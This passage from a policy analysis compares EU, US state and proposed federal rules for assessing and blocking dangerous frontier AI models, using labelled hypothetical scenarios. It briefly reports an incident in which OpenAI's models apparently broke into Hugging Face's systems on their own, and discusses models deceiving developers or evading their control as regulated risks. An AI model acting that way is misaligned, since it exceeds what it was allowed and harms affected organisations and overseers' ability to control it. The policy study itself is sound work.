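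The exemption follows the same reasoning as Google's policy on theft and has the same weakness. The Code doesn't explain how to judge whether a model is "inferior" when it is worse on average but better at writing exploits. The AI Office should require an exempt model to be inferior at every task relevant to the listed risks.

### An invented model under both rules

Suppose a company fully assessed model A in January, with outside testers, and wants to release a cheaper model B in June. A rival sells a closed model, and a third company has published an open-weight model without safeguards. The scores are invented:

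| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | Rival's closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 55 | 52 | 70 | 60 |
| Writing exploits | 40 | 40 | 65 | 45 |
| Planning virology work | 30 | 38 | 45 | 41 |

B scores no higher than A on hacking. If B has the same safeguards and creates no new ways of causing harm, it is similarly safe for that risk, and the company doesn't need outside testers to examine its hacking skills. B's virology score is 8 points higher than A's, so the company must find outside testers for biological risks. The rival's model scores 45 on virology, but the company can't use it as a reference without knowing how it was built and protected.

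If these benchmarks cover all the relevant capabilities, the open-weight model is better than B at everything, and B is exempt from the security measures. The company must therefore pay outsiders to test B's biology skills but needn't protect its weights from theft. The reason for this difference is that anyone able to run stolen weights could run the open-weight model instead, whereas a novice who can't set up either could still use B through a website.

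Now suppose the company gives B a new tool that lets it work unattended inside a computer network for a week. B's benchmark scores stay the same, but the tool lets it carry out a kind of attack that A could not. B is no longer similarly safe with respect to hacking, and outside testers have to examine that risk too.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

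Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also request that a company add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may request safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". So the EU has a clear legal basis for recalling a model, which the US Commerce Department arguably lacked, but it has no detailed standard for when to do so.

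The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December there were no reports of a fine or a recall under these powers.

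The AI Office may struggle to check companies' judgements in any depth. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The drafting chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. But after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

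*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Act still binds companies that offer models in the EU without signing, but they have to demonstrate compliance in other ways. The assessment before launch is especially important for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish their models' weights, because a recall order would not affect copies already downloaded.

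## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The European code lets each company set its own limit on risk. California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 voted to set a limit by law, forbidding the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed the bill, and New York repealed its ban about three months after its governor signed it. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk but let them decide how much of it to accept.

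### SB 1047's bar on unreasonable risk

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold, at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have barred the developer from releasing the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

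Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, roughly what a careful company would do in the same position. An early draft of SB 1047 came closer to a requirement of proof. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, it required a developer to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about its model. The standard had softened by August 2024, when Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody would have to "prove" anything or prevent every harm.

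The law set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so a company planning a launch would not have known exactly where the limit lay. But the limit did not depend on the company's own policy. If a developer had found a serious danger and released the model anyway, the attorney general could have sued, and a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The duty applied before release, but no official had to approve a model in advance, so any official judgement would normally have come afterwards.

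### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom rejected the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it covered only the most expensive models. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

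Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Wiener replied that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

Newsom's criticism of SB 1047's compute threshold was fair, but it is a weak reason to reject the release standard, because the legislature could have changed the threshold and kept the standard. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no bar on release but keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the part of SB 1047 he had criticised most. A crude threshold is easier to defend in SB 53 because it does less damage when it leads only to paperwork. But the law lacks the provision of SB 1047 that could have stopped a dangerous release.

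### How New York's ban disappeared

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as first introduced in March 2025, contained a similar ban. The bill counted harm by a human attacker only if the developer had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely" (New York State Senate, 2025). This was a marginal-risk test, but the bill did not specify what to compare the model with.

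The legislature removed that test before passing the bill in June. The New York State Senate's amended text required that the developer's activities be a "substantial factor" in the harm, that the attacker's conduct be reasonably foreseeable, and that better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm. This made it harder for a developer to escape responsibility by arguing that the attacker could have used a rival's model, because a model can be a substantial factor in an attack that might have happened anyway.

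New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so the ban appears to have been in force for about a week in March.

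| | RAISE Act passed in June 2025 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on release | If release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None based on risk |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Test results | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
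| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order to stop a violation | Attorney general can seek one | Not provided for |
| Power to write detailed rules | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The final text of New York's law (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids a large developer to deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. A developer that doesn't file owes a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The law therefore lets New York object to a release because the developer has no current statement, but not because the model is dangerous.

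The new office is a gain because it can require companies to report or publish more than the law lists. It could use this power to demand better evidence about each model. It probably could not restore the ban, since the legislature repealed it and described the office's additional powers in terms of reporting and publication.

### Frameworks, reports and audits

California's SB 53 grew out of a working group that Newsom convened. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the group's approach as "trust, but verify". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after technology industry lobbying.

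*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and decides whether to release a model. The company must follow its framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model by launch day. This timing is a weakness for open-weight models, because the public may first learn of a danger when the weights are already available to download.

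Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would include a dishonest claim that rival models are just as dangerous. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

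Frontier developers below the revenue limit don't have to have a framework, and their launch reports need only cover basic facts such as a model's languages and intended uses. A well-funded start-up could therefore train a dangerous model years before it had to publish anything about its dangers.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires frameworks and annual independent audits from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial stake in the developer or receiving pay that depends on their findings. The audits are a useful addition because, as the law firm Akerman notes, California and New York have no clear way of verifying that a developer follows its own framework. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the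 law's rules on frameworks and reports, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model would give novices substantial help with a chemical weapon, but its framework allows the chief executive to approve the launch after weighing the benefits. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the launch under the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025. The three current laws allow the launch if the company follows its framework and summarises the test results accurately, and an Illinois auditor could find that it had complied in full.

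### What counts as a catastrophe

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of "catastrophic risk" almost word for word. It differs from the definitions of "critical harm" in the two earlier texts:

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act passed in June 2025 | SB 53, final RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
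| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Creating or using one | Creating or using one | Expert-level help with creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | The model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for an attack | The model acts without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it | The model acts without meaningful human oversight |
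| Information available elsewhere | Excluded, unless the other source is a covered model | No exclusion | Excluded, unless the other source is a foundation model |

The narrower wording on cyberattacks leaves out much of what worried officials about Fable 5. If a criminal gets an exploit from a model and directs the attack himself, the model has not acted without human oversight, so even an attack that cost over $1 billion would probably fall outside the current definition. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack if the model had given precise instructions and the target was critical infrastructure. Several companies include these attacks in their frameworks, but the three state laws don't appear to require it.

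### Whether other AI models count as "elsewhere"

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative". A rival's model did not count as another source if it was above the bill's size and cost thresholds, but a smaller AI model could count.

SB 53 excludes information that the public can already find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. The laws define a foundation model as any AI model, whatever its size, that is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. Information that is publicly available only from other general-purpose AI models is therefore not excluded, even if those models are small and free.

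Imagine that a new frontier model explains how to get past a difficult step in making a chemical weapon. Whether the resulting risk falls within each definition depends on where else the public can find substantially the same explanation:

| Other public source | SB 1047 | SB 53, final RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook in public libraries | Excluded | Excluded |
| A free chatbot using a small general-purpose model | Excluded | Included |
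| A rival's frontier model | Included | Included |
| None | Included | Included |

The current state baseline for information is thus close to a world without general-purpose AI, in which people still have books, websites and specialised software. Anthropic used nearly the opposite baseline in its June comparison, which found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the outputs in the Amazon report. That finding would not exclude those outputs from the state definition, though the fact that some of the flaws were in public catalogues might. The state baseline also helps prevent risk creep, because the developer of a tenth similar model cannot use the previous nine as the point of comparison.

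The exclusion has gaps, however. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the baseline could rise as AI-written material spreads across the web. The exclusion also covers only information, not actions such as a model carrying out an attack by itself. The main definition depends on whether a model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, and the laws don't settle whether a developer could still argue that its contribution was immaterial if attackers already had a rival's model.

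The bigger limitation is that the definition affects only what companies assess and report, not what they may release. When a company decides under its own framework whether a model's danger is acceptable, it can still compare the model with a rival's, as Google's policy allows. A developer could therefore disclose a risk measured against a world without general-purpose AI, then approve the release because other companies' models are just as dangerous.

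### The first year of disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and some companies have complied with it while publishing very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, whose "barebones framework" describes its safety practices in cursory and general terms. Its competitors typically provide much more detail, but Bullock sees no realistic way for California to require xAI to match them.

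Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks, with overall results from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) and a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the science doesn't fully explain the low scores. The companies published these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, so the scores are better evidence of the starting point for California's law than of its effects.

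Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which give an attorney general little to enforce, because a company can hardly break a promise to consider something. SB 53 may even encourage such wording, since a company risks a penalty for breaking a firm promise but not for declining to make one. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

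SB 53 also did not cover the most prominent incident of its first year, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener called the omission a mistake. It results largely from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

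Both SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have covered near misses. Their definitions of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in met that test, but the state would have had a much stronger basis for demanding a report. If most reports are due only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened, the state will learn little about how to prevent such harm.

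There is also little enforcement to judge. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that in February Attorney General Rob Bonta was hiring AI expertise and investigating xAI over sexualised images of real people, not catastrophic risk. By early December there were no reports of a penalty under SB 53. This could mean that companies are complying, that the law requires so little that it is hard to violate, or that the state can't detect violations.

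*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, gives the most detailed guidance on improving SB 53. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence before committing to stricter rules. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. It also identifies early choices that will shape the law's effect, including which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and which incident reports officials should examine first.

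These are sensible priorities, and the Hugging Face case supports the one on incidents. But better evidence alone will not produce a release standard. Even if a report shows that a model is dangerous, SB 53 gives California no power to keep it off the market. The state would have to rely on other laws, public pressure or the company's own judgement.

### Whether states can judge a model

Bullock argues that states lack the staff, expertise and legal reach to do much more than require disclosure. He thinks Illinois's audit provisions are well designed, but the law gives no explicit power to write detailed rules, and its requirements for auditors are vague. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors may compete to cause developers the least trouble. Independence rules don't remove this incentive, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may still want to be hired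 again. New York can write rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as a federal department could.

His objection is strongest when a state decides for itself whether a model is safe. To apply the "unreasonable risk" standard well, officials or courts would need to understand capability tests, safeguards and what attackers can already do. States could hire some of this expertise, and from January 2027 New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws. But they would still lack access to classified information about foreign attackers and secret vulnerabilities. Disclosure rules are much easier to enforce, because a state official can notice that a company has published no virology results without being an expert in virology.

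State politicians reply that Congress left them little choice. "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," said State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, so their rules can effectively become a national standard. These are good reasons for states to act, but they don't show that states can judge the models themselves.

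On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced several AI bills, which draft federal legislation could override if Congress adopted it. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one of them, AB 1, as building on SB 53. The proposals include independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Another bill, SB 27, would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and could let the government cap how quickly, or how far, capabilities advance. To enforce such a cap, California would have to measure a new model's capabilities and decide what level is too high, which none of the three current laws requires a state to do.

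## Federal proposals: a power to block, or evaluation without one

None of the three state laws lets officials stop the release of a dangerous model, and most states lack the expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous. A federal agency could do both if Congress gave it the power and the staff. During 2026, legislators, AI companies and campaigners published about ten proposals for federal rules, none of which Congress had passed by early December. The proposals differ most on whether an agency should be able to block a model it finds too dangerous, and on whether federal rules should replace state laws.

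### Anthropic's test for blocking a model

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes duties for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties cover four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

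Every six months, each developer would publish an assessment of the risks from its models. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted version, get access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review. A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
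- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found that the models, as deployed, pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic does not quantify "significant". It recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's definition, which would also adopt California's baseline of something close to a world without general-purpose AI.

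This power to block is limited because no outsider has to examine each model before launch. The evaluator reviews six-monthly reports, and the developer publishes its findings about a new model when deploying it. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public after only its developer had judged it safe. The agency could restrict the model afterwards, unless the developer had released the weights.

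Anthropic proposes several checks on abuse by the agency, which legislators could combine. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, though it could take temporary measures if a catastrophe were imminent. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court review.

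The framework doesn't specify who has to prove what. If the agency had to sue, it would normally bear the burden of proof, as plaintiffs do in civil cases. Suppose the acceptable limit is a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.2% to 5%. Whichever side bears the burden would lose, because the agency couldn't prove that the risk is above 1% and the developer couldn't prove that it is below. Anthropic's version favours release, because an evaluator who calls the evidence inconclusive has not found a significant risk. A better rule would let the agency delay a model for a few weeks if it scored highly on dangerous tasks and the evaluation was inconclusive.

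Some senators have considered putting more of the burden on developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes negotiations in September over a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models.

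### The narrower test in Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

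An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, but the draft's test of "imminent" risk is much narrower than the June test of "significant" risk. In June, Anthropic had used "imminent" only for emergencies that might justify action before a court ruled. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be very dangerous for years without an attack being imminent, so by the time officials knew the test was met, it would probably be too late to prevent the harm.

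Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill after similar criticism from safety advocates.

### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

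OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the resulting risk, and could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and how it had responded to them.

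The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. Congress would set a time limit for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement is therefore only as strong as CAISI's capacity, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary named after the blueprint.

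For example, suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes a team 30 days, and the legal limit is 45 days. If five companies submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two evaluations on time, and the other three companies can launch on day 45 without a completed evaluation. A company that wanted to hide a problem with its model would have an incentive to submit it when CAISI was busy.

A deadline is still useful, because without one an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless product indefinitely. Congress could have the review period begin only when the developer has given CAISI full access, and allow one extension if early results are alarming. It could also fund enough teams to handle several launches at once.

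OpenAI opposes a veto mainly because CAISI is a young institution that should build expertise and credibility before it takes on more responsibility. OpenAI also wants several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". A damning public evaluation might stop some launches, since customers and investors would read it. OpenAI's proposal would add some commercial pressure by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. But the ban as described requires only that an evaluation took place, so a developer could ignore CAISI's advice and still sell to the government.

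Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a blueprint from December, also calls for mandatory government testing before release. It proposes that governments set safety standards and raises the possibility of banning the most dangerous capabilities.

### From licensed auditors to a power to block

The bills in Congress became stricter over the year. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft relies on disclosure and audits, according to Bullock, who calls it the best federal framework proposed up to that point. CAISI would receive $100 million a year and would license independent auditors to assess whether developers' precautions were adequate. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety reports, which would let it require more than xAI's cursory framework provides.

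The draft is weakest on what happens after an audit finds problems. CAISI could penalise a developer for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock finds no clear penalty for ignoring the auditor's conclusions.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Those with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. The auditor would judge whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. The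 bill also included an emergency power.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger ones have joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much a developer has to do before a launch:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent auditors and has no binding federal safety standards.
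- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations for testing, but no company could release an advanced model without government approval.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. They would test models before the company used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet federal standards.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government would have only an emergency power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes this power as applying to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". During that period, even this bill would use a test much like the one in Anthropic's criticised draft.

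In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory federal evaluation before deployment. Under the Senate text, the Energy Department, which has long experience with nuclear weapons, would test advanced systems and use the results to recommend standards and licensing rules. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the department would also have to develop options for government control, including nationalisation, in case tests suggested superintelligence was likely. Testing before writing standards is sensible when nobody knows what the standards should be, but early applicants would not know what results would be good enough.

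### Hazard levels with matching safeguards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned proposal from November, would grade models by hazard level, as the government grades nuclear facilities, and base each model's safeguards on its level. Federal agencies and national laboratories would publish the levels within six months, after checking them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models and check the safeguards while each model was being built, as Pentagon staff do in weapons factories.

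Under this approach, a model's hazard level would not depend on what competitors have released. A model would not need fewer safeguards because a rival was equally dangerous, just as a nuclear facility doesn't get a lower hazard category because a similar one stands next door. Hazard levels would therefore prevent the gradual rise in risk that comparisons with rivals allow.

But a nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure, while a model's level would depend on test scores, which vary with how the testers run the test. The proposal also doesn't specify what would happen if a civilian model that was nearly ready for launch had inadequate safeguards. Its penalties are mostly for defence contractors that hide risks.

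The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Trigger | Standard | Who decides on release | Deadline | Consequence | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus company size | No "significant risk" of catastrophe with safeguards on | Developer, then agency or court | Reports every six months | Fines, bans on further models, limits on use | In line with California's |
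| OpenAI's blueprint | Most capable models | None | Developer | Set by Congress; if missed, developer may release | Published findings | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Adequate precautions, in the auditor's view | Developer | Regular audits | Penalties for avoiding the audit | None described |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | "Acceptable" mitigation | Developer, subject to an emergency power | Annual audit for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None described |
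| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Federal safety standards | Commerce secretary can block | Most duties begin after 18 months | Release blocked, civil penalties | Left to the standards |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Government approval | New regulator | Before release | No release without approval | None described |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Advanced systems | Federal evaluation | Energy Department | Before deployment | No deployment without evaluation | None described |
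| Hazard levels | Most advanced models | Safeguards that match the level | Not specified | Levels published within six months | Not specified for civilian models | Fixed hazard levels |

### One dangerous model under each proposal

Suppose the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion is 2% if nobody has general-purpose AI. It is 9% with the rival models already on sale, and would be 10% if a large developer released its new model too. The new model's safeguards are about as good as its rivals', and officials know of no attack in preparation. The new model would thus belong to a very dangerous group but add only one percentage point to the risk.

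| Proposal | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Released, possibly restricted later | An evaluator may or may not call the risk "significant" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Released | No attack is imminent |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Released after evaluation | CAISI can only recommend |
| Great American AI Act draft | Released | The developer can ignore a bad audit |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Probably released | There is no emergency, though an auditor may object |
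| SAFE AI Act, once fully in force | Blocked if federal standards limit absolute risk | The commerce secretary can refuse |
| MONITOR Act | Depends on the criteria for approval | The developer needs permission |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Held until evaluated | The evaluation comes before any settled standard |
| Hazard levels | Released once its safeguards match its level | Rivals' models don't affect the level |

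If each attack costs $1 billion, blocking this model would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year, and rival models would still account for $70 million. Blocking it might cost defenders more than the $10 million saved.

Anthropic's equal-treatment rule is a better starting point because it would require the agency to hold equally capable rivals to the same standard, which could also remove some of the $70 million. The rule would need to cover models nearly as capable, or a rival could argue that its slightly weaker product was not equivalent.

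The bills that let officials block a release allow this approach but don't require it, at least as Hashim and colleagues describe them. A power to block is much more useful if the regulator can also reopen earlier approvals.

### Limits on capability and on use inside companies

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, particularly if it helps build its successor. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how much AI research AI does and let it ask developers for their internal figures, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides.

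In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the company's June framework. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company produced such a model every six months, it would spend a third to a half of that time waiting. Evaluators could use the wait to look for problems before the model influenced its successor. The rule's effect would depend on how officials define "much stronger", since a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

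OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a way to measure such jumps. On 30 November they proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their suggested yardstick, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

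**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)**

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would have to be set as a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and falls fairly smoothly during training, so a developer could predict when a model would reach a limit. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem with others. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful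 results.

Kaplan's objections are strong. A company could stop the first stage of training just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking. Giving a model more time to work on a task can also improve its results without changing its perplexity, as happened with Mythos Preview in the UK institute's hacking tests. Perplexity might work as one of several triggers for closer examination, but a regulator should not treat a model as safe just because it has not reached the limit.

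### Whether companies would capture the regulator

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The phrase can refer to the worry that large companies might support expensive rules because small competitors can't afford them, or to the separate worry that large companies might gain too much influence over the agency that judges them.

Khan compares OpenAI's required evaluations and audits to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic's size conditions largely address this concern by exempting any developer with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. But they would also exempt a start-up that spent $900 million on a very dangerous model. A quick, free government test for every model above the compute threshold would close that gap without imposing the full cost of compliance on small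 companies.

The second worry is harder to answer. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure AI systems that improve themselves. CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. She recommends public consultation and written reasons for each change.

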